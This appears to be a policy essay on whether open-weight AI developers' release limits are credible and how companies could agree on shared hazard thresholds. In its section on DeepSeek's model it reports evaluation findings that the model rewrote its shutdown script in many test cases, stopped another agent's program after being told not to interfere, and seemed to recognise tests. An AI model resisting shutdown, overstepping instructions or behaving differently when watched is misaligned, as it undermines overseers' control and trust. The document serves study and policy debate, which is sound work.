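OpenAI also had decent commercial reasons to wait. Moonshot published Kimi K2 on the day Altman announced the second delay, and a weaker American model launched a week later would have compared badly with it. OpenAI then released GPT-5, a stronger closed model, two days after gpt-oss, so the free model had little time to compete with OpenAI's strongest paid model. A company that cared only about sales might have chosen much the same dates, though this doesn't show that Altman gave a false reason.

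The delay also made the model easier to approve. OpenAI assessed gpt-oss's marginal risk by comparing it with other open models. The closest on practical laboratory know-how was Kimi K2, which would have been only a few days old in mid-July.

OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be below "High", so its limit did not require it to withhold the model. The episode is evidence that OpenAI will take about three weeks to check. It is unknown what OpenAI would have done if the model had reached "High", since it had announced the model months earlier and watched Chinese developers take the lead in open weights.

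### Meta closes its best model, then opens a small one

Meta's record is longer and harder to interpret. In April 2025, two months after promising not to release high-risk models, it published two Llama 4 models and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which it did not publish. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough to justify releasing it. So the first large model Meta withheld after stating its limit seems to have stayed private because it was disappointing.

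On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark and kept the weights private. The day before, it had replaced its 2025 policy, including the instruction "Do not release". In its safety report, Meta found the remaining risks acceptable for use in Meta AI, and it does not appear to have named any threshold as the reason for keeping the weights private. If Muse Spark had reached the old limit, Meta could have said so and earned some credit for withholding the weights.

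Commercial motives explain the decision more easily than danger does. Meta had put a new team under Alexandr Wang in charge of its models, could run them in its own assistant, and would have given the result to competitors by publishing it. Danger can't be ruled out, because a model can be safe enough to offer through a filtered service but unsafe to publish. But that reason would have reflected well on Meta, and companies usually publicize such reasons.

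Meta's turn back toward openness in August is further evidence about why it kept the April version of Muse Spark closed. Publishing the small Muse Glimmer fits either a safety or a commercial motive, since it is both less dangerous and less valuable than the flagship. Zuckerberg's promise to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 is more revealing, because a later version is unlikely to be much less capable than the April one. If Meta thought it safe to open, danger is a poor explanation for keeping the earlier one closed. Meta could answer that it had since found better safeguards, or that Kimi K3 had changed what people could already download. The second answer would be a marginal-risk argument, even though Meta's policy was supposed to depend on what a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

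In September, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse launch over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said this while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. This might be the kind of case the record lacks, but only if the delay was tied to a published threshold and to a decision about weights. A chief executive's remark in an argument about regulation is weak evidence of either.

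### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Closed developers have had written limits for longer. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic also added public safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

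That same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a state weapons programme. The pledge had not constrained Anthropic while its models were clearly harmless, and the company removed it around the time when keeping it might have meant stopping.

An open developer should take this seriously, because Anthropic built its reputation on caution and still judged that a one-sided promise would put it at too great a disadvantage with rivals close behind. The new condition also makes Anthropic's conduct depend on its rivals, because the circumstances in which it said it would stop no longer exist once a competitor catches up.

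But withholding a model's weights is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development. A company that stops training falls behind in everything, while a company that withholds weights can keep training and sell the model as a service. DeepSeek or Meta could keep a release limit and give up much less than Anthropic would have by pausing. A developer without enough computers to serve its own customers would give up more. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers within days of launching K3, so it would have lost more by withholding the weights.

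Anthropic also changed its rule in public, before it had broken it, and people can at least argue with a published revision.

Anthropic later postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to give itself more time for safeguards, 刘 reports. Two months is a significant delay in this industry, and Anthropic chose it after deleting the sentence that might have required it. A company can evidently be more careful than its policy requires, but Anthropic's rivals can't plan around that, because it has published nothing that would let them predict when it will do so again.

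### What Chinese developers promised, and what followed

DeepSeek first made safety promises two years before it published its release policy. In December 2024, it and 16 other Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, drawn up by a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect their systems and be open about what the models could do. They did not set a level of danger at which they would withhold weights. When to withhold them was becoming a practical question, because DeepSeek and Moonshot had just released open reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted the following month.

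For a long time, outsiders could see little of DeepSeek's test results. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* (2025) relied on one person familiar with the matter to report that DeepSeek had run frontier-risk tests internally. Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not publish their findings. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, add that the scope and timing of the tests were unknown, and link the secrecy to Beijing's caution about such information. DeepSeek may well have kept its promise to test, but outsiders could not tell whether any result would have stopped a release.

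Z.ai had made a firmer promise and kept it late. Under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, as Meta did. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework in time for the Paris summit of February 2025, to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. Meta published its framework days before the summit. Z.ai still had none when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The framework it eventually wrote with Concordia AI came more than eighteen months after the deadline and consists of recommendations. Z.ai faced no visible consequences for missing the deadline, a problem with promises that nobody is responsible for checking.

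Outside testing has improved faster than developers' promises. By November 2026, Tencent had brought in Fangcun AI and the Israeli-American company Alice to review its Hy4 model, and Z.ai had worked with Concordia AI on the risks of its models, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. DeepSeek followed with the most detailed public assessment of the three.

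### What outsiders can check about DeepSeek

DeepSeek's release policy was one day old on 4 December 2026, so it has no track record. So far, outsiders can check only the committee, the documents DeepSeek publishes and the tests that others have run.

Press reports of DeepSeek's policy don't name the committee's members. The policy and China's 2023 trial rules on ethics review both require at least seven people, but the national rules also call for some members from outside the institution. Yicai Global reports only that DeepSeek may invite outside experts. If the committee is meant to satisfy the national rules, DeepSeek should be able to say who its outside members are. It is also unclear whether the committee could hold out against the founder, Liang Wenfeng, who still controls the company.

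The documents leave gaps, because DeepSeek keeps the safety margin in its internal records. DeepSeek can also respond to an unacceptable risk by pausing the release, switching to another version of the model or removing the dangerous ability. Removing the ability would be the best outcome for everyone, but outsiders couldn't distinguish the resulting model from one that had never been dangerous, so they would learn that the limit had worked only if DeepSeek told them.

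The tests provide more evidence. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, covers hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek paid Concordia a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the result. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and published the findings without giving DeepSeek a veto. It compared the August model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

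The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help someone find and exploit security flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help people fix failed experiments or interpret DNA and protein sequences. Compared with the April version, it was worse at hiding its attempts to manipulate people and more inclined to avoid persuasion on harmful topics, though still clearly less inclined to do so than the other models.

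In Concordia's tests, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without external guardrails and in 12 percent with them. When attackers adapted their methods to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. The figures without guardrails are the relevant ones for deciding whether to publish weights.

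Fangcun AI tested a different model, V4.1 Flash, in October and got results similar to Concordia's. Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek, so this agreement is better evidence of Concordia's independence than any contract. The Straits Times also reports that in one long task the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, after testers had told it not to interfere.

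Both groups warn that the models often seemed to recognise a test. dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026) reports that researchers at Fudan University found the same ability in leading Chinese and Western models that November. The results could make the models look better than they are if they behave better when they notice a test, or worse if they were playing along with an obviously artificial shutdown.

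Concordia tested the model through DeepSeek's public interface and did not retrain it, so its assessment was not a worst-case test and provides limited evidence about a release limit. Brian Tse co-wrote both the assessment and the framework that asks developers to consider maliciously retrained versions before they publish, so he and his colleagues would presumably have wanted more access.

The other limit is that the assessment came too late for Concordia to influence the release. According to NVIDIA (2026), the weights had been on Hugging Face since 13 August, more than three months before the assessment appeared.

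Given this result, the model would probably have been L1 in every area under the new policy, because its abilities were all below those of the best open models. DeepSeek doesn't require a red-line analysis or the committee's approval at L1. (GLM-5.3's weights came out about two weeks later, so in hacking DeepSeek would have had to compare its model with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.) CAISI had put the April version about eight months behind the frontier in overall ability. While that gap lasts, DeepSeek is unlikely to reach L3 in many areas, and its strictest rule restricts it very little.

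A promise about a distant situation is easy to make, but the distance also makes it easier to believe that DeepSeek didn't design the rule around a particular model it wanted to sell. Neither point will matter once DeepSeek builds a model at the frontier and has to decide whether the margin is large enough.

### Marks of a credible limit

A rival deciding whether to rely on a limit could look for four things.

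The first is a public trigger, meaning a result that the developer has said in advance would stop a release.

Outsiders should test a model before its weights are public, and their findings should be able to change the release decision. Government testers tested Kimi K3 for eleven days, but Moonshot had already announced the date by which it would publish the weights.

A limit also needs a named decision-maker who answers for the result. OpenAI's leaders can decide without its safety group, which is a poor safeguard but makes clear who is responsible.

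The last mark of a credible limit is that the company has already given up users, money or a lead over its rivals to keep it. The other three are easy to promise and can be in place long before a dangerous model exists.

The table applies these marks to the developers that publish weights, with OpenAI judged on gpt-oss.

| Developer | Public trigger | Outside testing before release | Named decision-maker | Cost already borne |
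|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes, though the safety margin is private | Not shown; Concordia's came afterwards | Yes, a staff committee | None; the policy is one day old |
| Meta | Partly; it may now deploy high-risk models with mitigations | Unclear; Meta writes its own safety reports | Partly; executives, with a role promised to an independent board | None tied to its limit |
| OpenAI | Yes, the "High" threshold | Yes, in biology, with SecureBio | Yes, the company's leaders | Small; about three weeks, and the model passed |
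| Z.ai | Partly; its framework recommends red lines | Yes, by security partners | None found | Small; two weeks, before it had a framework |
| Thinking Machines | No | Yes, by four organisations | None found | None; Inkling was an easy case |

OpenAI has the best record of keeping to its stated limits, ahead of the developers more committed to openness. It also has the least to lose by withholding an open model, since it earns its money from closed ones. Among the companies that depend on publishing their models, Z.ai has given up the most, but only two weeks.

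DeepSeek could improve its score without waiting for a frontier model. It could have the next assessment done before it publishes the weights, give the testers a version they can retrain, and say in the model card which tier the model reached in each area. It would take longer to show that it keeps to its limits when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. That test would most likely come when a DeepSeek model matched the frontier in hacking while Moonshot or Z.ai was about to publish a similar model, and the committee had to decide whether to let the competitor publish first.

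## What an agreement could build on

A DeepSeek committee in that position would have an easier decision if Moonshot and Z.ai had already agreed to hold back the same kind of model. To agree on this, the companies would need rules that lead to the same decisions about the models they are likely to build, and some reason to believe that the others will follow theirs. They wouldn't need to share a view of openness.

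### Four models under three rules

On the invented hazard scale used earlier, the best open-weight model scores 60 and the best hosted model, the frontier, scores 85. One developer has an absolute limit of 75. A second publishes a model if it scores at most 10 points above the best open one. A third uses DeepSeek's tiers, and for simplicity its red line is also set at 75, though a real red line is defined by an outcome and wouldn't convert neatly into a score. Each developer considers the same four models.

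| Model's score | Absolute limit of 75 | At most 10 points above the best open model | DeepSeek's tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | Publish | Publish | L1: publish after a safety assessment |
| 68 | Publish | Publish (adds 8) | L2: publish if the red-line analysis and the committee allow it |
| 80 | Withhold | Withhold (adds 20) | L2: the red-line analysis should stop it |
| 88 | Withhold | Withhold (adds 28) | L3: withhold, because there is no safety margin |

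All three developers would publish the model at 58 and probably the one at 68, and all three would withhold the other two. A developer who believed in unconditional openness would publish all four.

Then a developer that has agreed to nothing publishes a model at 80.

| Model's score | Absolute limit of 75 | At most 10 points above the best open model | DeepSeek's tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | Publish | Publish | L1 |
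| 68 | Publish | Publish | L1, down from L2 |
| 80 | Withhold | Publish (adds nothing) | L2, past the red line |
| 88 | Withhold | Publish (adds 8) | L3, past the red line |

The second developer has kept its rule throughout, and may now publish the model at 88, which is more dangerous than the outsider's model or anything the closed companies sell. The first developer still withholds both models.

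DeepSeek's tiers hold up better here than the plain marginal rule, because the outsider's model is still below the hosted frontier and the model at 88 stays in L3. But if a closed company launched a hosted model at 95, the model at 88 would drop to L2, which has looser conditions.

So the three developers could sign a joint statement about these four models today and disagree about it the day after the outsider's release.

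### What the parties would have to share

The tables work only because all developers score their models on one scale. In practice each company runs its own tests, and small choices change the results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives one example, the amount of text a model may generate while it attempts a simulated break-in. Raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. Two honest companies could test the same model with different allowances and put it on opposite sides of 75. Companies would have to agree on the allowance, and also on worst-case testing for open-weight candidates.

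The second thing to share is the reference set and its date. A list updated every morning raises the marginal allowance in the example from 70 to 90 on the day of the outsider's release, while a list fixed on January 1 keeps it at 70 until the parties meet again. The parties also have to agree on what counts as the frontier. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and a developer that counts such a model will place the frontier higher than one that counts only models on general sale. Closed companies could help here by lending testers versions of their models that don't refuse requests.

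Open developers will want to know why the agreement asks them to hold back a model at 80 when, in the example, closed companies already sell access to one at 85. The safeguards on a hosted service partly justify the difference, but open developers would still bear most of the burden. The agreement also has to set a separate limit for each kind of danger, as DeepSeek's tiers do. Otherwise, a release that went too far in hacking would loosen the limit on biology too.

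Notice before release matters because the order of releases can change which models the marginal rule allows. Suppose the best open model scores 60, and two developers have unreleased models that score 68 and 77. The rule would allow the first and block the second. But if the first developer publishes on Monday, the second can publish on Wednesday, because its model then adds only 9 points. A month's notice would let the parties judge the two models together, and would give outsiders time to test them and defenders time to prepare.

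Last, the parties need to decide beforehand how to respond when an outsider goes past the line. They could agree to hold at 75 for six months while testers find out what people can do with the outsider's model, and then decide together whether to move. Without such a clause, each party would decide alone, in a hurry and under pressure from its sales team.

### Withholding if the others do

The three developers would keep such an agreement under different conditions. On paper, the developer with the absolute limit withholds the models scoring 80 and 88 whatever anyone else does. The marginal-risk developer withholds the model at 80 only until the best open model reaches 70, and the model at 88 only until the best open model reaches 78. Under this rule, its restraint depends on the others' restraint even without commercial pressure. The restraint of the developer with DeepSeek's tiers depends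 partly on the closed companies, because they set the score at which its strictest conditions begin.

Even a developer with a fixed limit will be influenced by what its rivals do. An example could use invented payoffs for one such developer's model at 80, with a single rival in the same position.

| | Rival withholds | Rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer withholds | 4 | 0 |
| Developer publishes | 3 | 2 |

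The developer most prefers that both withhold (a payoff of 4), because the public is safer and neither loses users. Publishing alone (3) wins users but does harm that the developer would regret. Both publishing is worth 2, and withholding alone is the worst outcome (0). If *p* is the chance that the rival withholds, withholding is worth 4*p* on average and publishing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Withholding is the better choice when *p* is above two thirds.

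Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both sides want the cooperative outcome, but doubt about each other stops them. This doubt adds up quickly in a larger group. If each of three rivals independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all three do is about 73 percent, which is just enough for the developer to withhold its model. At 80 percent each, the chance is 51 percent, and the developer publishes even though it thinks each rival is probably honest.

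If being the only one to publish were worth 5 to the developer instead of 3, no degree of trust would be enough to make it withhold, because it would do better by publishing whether or not its rival did. It would need a penalty or a payment to withhold. A company like Moonshot, which can't serve all its customers, may be closer to this case than Meta is.

No developer could secretly break an agreement to withhold certain open-weight models, because releasing the weights is a public act and anyone can then test the model. This is an advantage over agreements on missiles, which a state can hide. But the proof comes too late to do anything about the copies. Assurance therefore has to come earlier, from signs that a developer's limit is credible, such as outside tests before release and a record of having given something up.

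There is little evidence of that kind on the Chinese side, though it is growing. 刘 doubts that any company in so competitive an industry will strictly keep promises it wrote for itself once they conflict with its commercial interests. The doubt applies equally to American companies.

### Testing open and closed models alike

Amodei supports mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, the proposal that would require the least of open developers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that both companies wanted regulators to concentrate on specific risks and misuse. That position is compatible with mandatory testing, since tests are one way to find out whether a model poses a specific risk.

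In August, by contrast, the US government finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. Tech Brew suggests that the administration may want more American open models after the alarm about Chinese ones. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, so developers such as Moonshot and Mistral can't build on it or match its standard.

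An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the reasons for government supervision of safety controls on closed models also apply to open ones. It addresses the common objection that testing an open model's safety controls is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes in minutes. That objection applies to tests of whether a model refuses requests, but not to worst-case testing.

An agreement would need more than tests. Tests would give the parties a shared scale, but Amodei named no pass mark, so two governments could run the same tests on the model at 80 and reach opposite decisions.

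### A trade for the closed companies' weights

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes an exchange, whereas most proposals ask only open developers to give something up. The leading American companies want Congress to give them an antitrust safe harbour, meaning legal protection for cooperating against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models by Chinese firms. Under the proposal, any company that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

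The institute's aim is as much commercial as protective. It says that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American models. It blames this largely on American companies releasing weights only as occasional one-offs, so startups choosing a model to build on can't count on another release.

The safe harbour would matter for any agreement on release limits. Rivals who jointly decide which products to hold back, or who tell each other their launch dates, can draw scrutiny under competition law, and companies following the notice clause would be doing roughly that. The proposal covers cooperation to improve safety as well as to prevent theft, so it might protect them.

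It also answers open developers' frequent complaint that safety negotiations only restrict what can be released, because a closed company that wanted the benefit would have to release something. The schedule also creates a risk, because a company that must publish in March and whose model fails its evaluation in February will press the evaluators hard unless it can offer a weaker model instead.

The institute says these models would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to expose the companies' intellectual property. It thinks there is a zone where models meet all three conditions, "even if it is narrow". If danger and usefulness rose together, the zone would run from 60 on the hazard scale, where the best open model sits, to the limit of 75. After the outsider's release at 80, the zone would disappear, because any model good enough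 to compete would exceed the limit.

Danger and usefulness don't always go together, which leaves some room for an agreement. A company could build a model that beats every open rival at translation and office work but knows little virology. That room could disappear for hacking, which is very hard to separate from ordinary programming.

The larger weakness is that Chinese developers are missing. The plan exists to win users back from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models, so their makers have no reason to join. An American pact might make American open releases safer and more regular while Moonshot and Z.ai published whatever they liked. Someone could offer Chinese companies a similar exchange, perhaps access to shared tests or foreign markets, but that would be a different proposal with different supporters in Washington.

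### A common floor under the companies' own thresholds

A July 2026 paper by Anterola and colleagues, who worked with CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, comes closest to proposing a specific threshold. They define harmonization as a minimum threshold for all companies and a single procedure for measuring it. Any company could still set a stricter threshold.

For hacking, they start from expected harm, which is the number of attacks in a year times the chance of success times the damage per success. By their rough figures, before AI, criminals made 80 million phishing attempts a year to steal login details, a tenth succeeded, and each success cost $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. The harm from a model is whatever it adds to such totals, which they then multiply by a factor for how the company releases the model. Access through a public API counts as 1, tightly controlled access as less,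 and open weights can count as more.

One estimate is that a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through an API. To bring that below $1 billion, a threshold taken from a California law on catastrophic AI risk, the company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what a public API gives them. By this estimate, nobody could publish the weights of such a model and stay below the threshold.

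Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are weak. They chose most of the inputs themselves as illustrations, and they counted the benefit to defenders as zero, although open developers and their critics disagree about exactly that benefit. The estimate would still be about $18 billion if better defences cancelled out all the harm from phishing and other low-skill crime, but a supporter of open weights could fairly ask for an estimate of the benefit to defenders before accepting any of it.

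The threshold they propose doesn't depend on the dollar estimate. No model before 2026 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in six of ten. Their lowest threshold would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole attack even once within a fixed limit of 100 million tokens. They want higher thresholds for models that find flaws on their own and for those that break into well-defended targets.

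The events of that April make the clearest case for a common floor. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as "High" and added safeguards because its policy required them. Mythos Preview did better on the same test and triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which no longer contained a threshold for hacking. Anthropic restricted the model anyway, but a rival could not have predicted that from the policy.

Their rule for lucky results does not prevent a single fluke from deciding the outcome, as it is meant to. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval around the success rate to be above zero, but with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, this happens whenever a model succeeds even once. A model that completes the attack 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in fifty. They do ask testers to fix the number of attempts beforehand,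 and parties to an agreement would have to insist on it.

When NIST tested Kimi K3, the model completed a 32-step simulated attack once in ten attempts. If NIST's conditions matched those that Anterola and colleagues have in mind, K3 was over their lowest threshold when it was published, and anyone can now download it. They describe the threshold as a trigger for stronger safeguards, not a rule about release. For a hosted model, those safeguards might be better monitoring. An open developer can strengthen little once the weights are public, so the parties would have to say whether the trigger means waiting, staged access or not publishing.

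Anterola and colleagues describe the hacking threshold as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable". Outsiders can run the test today, but no institution has the power to demand the rest of the evidence or to punish a company that ignores the result. The California law penalises a company for breaking its own safety framework, not for missing a standard shared with other companies.

In biology they could not set a threshold at all. The companies' wording is most similar there, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describing serious help to people with limited training who want a known weapon. But there is not yet a test that still separates strong models from weak ones, covers every stage of an attack, and has been checked by several companies. Current tests mostly cover the early stages, which depend on knowledge, and top models already score near the maximum on some of them. The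 later stages need equipment and practical skill. Because an attacker has to get through every stage, a large gain in knowledge may barely change the chance of success while the physical stages stay hard. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation is making those stages easier.

Biological weapons and hacking each pose a problem for a possible agreement. Almost everybody who accepts any limit accepts one on biological weapons, but the parties can't yet measure when a model reaches it. They can measure hacking ability fairly well, but they disagree about whether a limit on it is a good idea.

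Their third threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and a model would cross it if progress ran at five times the normal rate for at least three months. They calculate that Anthropic's models were improving at about 2.7 times the earlier rate when Mythos Preview appeared. They insist on measuring the normal rate over a fixed past period, because otherwise a steady acceleration would raise the baseline and no model would ever break the trend. A reference set without a date has the same problem. 刘 reports that Amodei has since gone further, suggesting on 30 November that companies consider a speed limit for AI that improves itself. That limit would govern how companies train models, whether or not they publish them.

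### Washington and Beijing

The nearest thing to a negotiation that includes the Chinese developers is between their government and the US government. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

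In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Each side would also be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he expected to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was to meet Xi, and that he wanted no illusions about the two countries' differences on AI.

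Bessent described an exchange of methods, with no threshold for withholding models and no promise to withhold any. The exchange could still supply the first item on the list, because governments that compare how they test models may end up with scores they both trust. They could also use the incident channel to warn each other about dangerous models. If Z.ai found that its next model could run a complete attack on a hospital, Beijing could tell Washington before the weights were released, and the two weeks Z.ai gave its partners in August could be extended.

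Beijing could probably stop its companies' releases, so an understanding between the two governments would also bind Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek together and remove much of their doubt about one another. But governments would then decide which models people may have, and the people who distrust limits distrust governments most. Those people might prefer a private agreement among developers that the two governments merely tolerated, though developers could leave it more easily.

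### Reasons to hesitate

In the Seoul commitments of 2024, the companies jointly promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the Carnegie Endowment hoped that such voluntary promises would grow into an informal international consensus. By December 2025, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, nine of twelve published safety policies had capability thresholds and nine had conditions for halting deployment, but each company had written its own.

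Developers can use similar wording for different thresholds. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that its lower biological threshold was too loosely specified for anyone to be confident whether a model passed it. It also wrote that many existing models already gave the "significant help" described in its higher threshold if the words were read literally, but that it had not meant them that way. Google DeepMind's hacking threshold depends on expected harm and OpenAI's on what a model can do, so a single model can cross one and not the other. Two developers could both sign a promise not to publish models that give "serious help with weapons" when one means 65 on the hazard scale and the other 85.

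Before signing, the parties could check with little effort whether they draw the line in the same place. Each could take a dozen models that are already public, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss, and write down which ones the proposed rule would have stopped. If one party would have stopped K3 and another would not, they would learn that their lines differ before anything depends on the answer.

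The same exercise would help answer what may be the open developers' best objection, that the cautious side has never said which models it would accept. In 2023, some people worried about biological weapons were already objecting to Llama 2, while others worried only about models that nobody had yet built, and it was hard for outsiders to tell the two groups apart. A developer that accepts a limit in principle can reasonably fear that it has accepted one on all its future models.

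The cautious side can partly defend itself by pointing out that nobody knows exactly which future models will be safe, and that this uncertainty doesn't make them safe. But it can say which existing models are safe and what evidence a new one would need. Amodei has taken a small step in this direction by welcoming an exemption for less capable models. The threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose for hacking goes further, since no model published before 2026 would have crossed it. A fixed waiting period would help too. If a developer knows that it can publish a model after nine months unless testers find a specific danger, it can plan around that, and an opponent can't keep blocking publication by asking for one more study.

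Open developers also worry that a limit they concede at 75 will be 65 in two years, because lowering it is easy once the testers, the reporting rules and the habit of asking permission are in place. Companies' own policies have mostly become looser. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", and OpenAI gave itself permission to relax safeguards if a rival does. Governments may tighten theirs instead, especially after an attack. An agreement could require the same evidence and the same majority to lower the limit as to raise it, give open developers some of the votes, and lapse after two years unless the parties renewed it.

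Finally, the people who would publish anything will not sign. Most of them don't matter to the agreement because they can't train a model anywhere near 75, but the outsider in the example can. Only a handful of developers are near the open frontier in hacking today, but training costs are falling and more companies will get there, so a group that includes every relevant developer this year probably won't in three years. The parties would do well to sign up Hugging Face and its Chinese counterparts too, since their refusal to host models above the line would at least hinder casual misusers.
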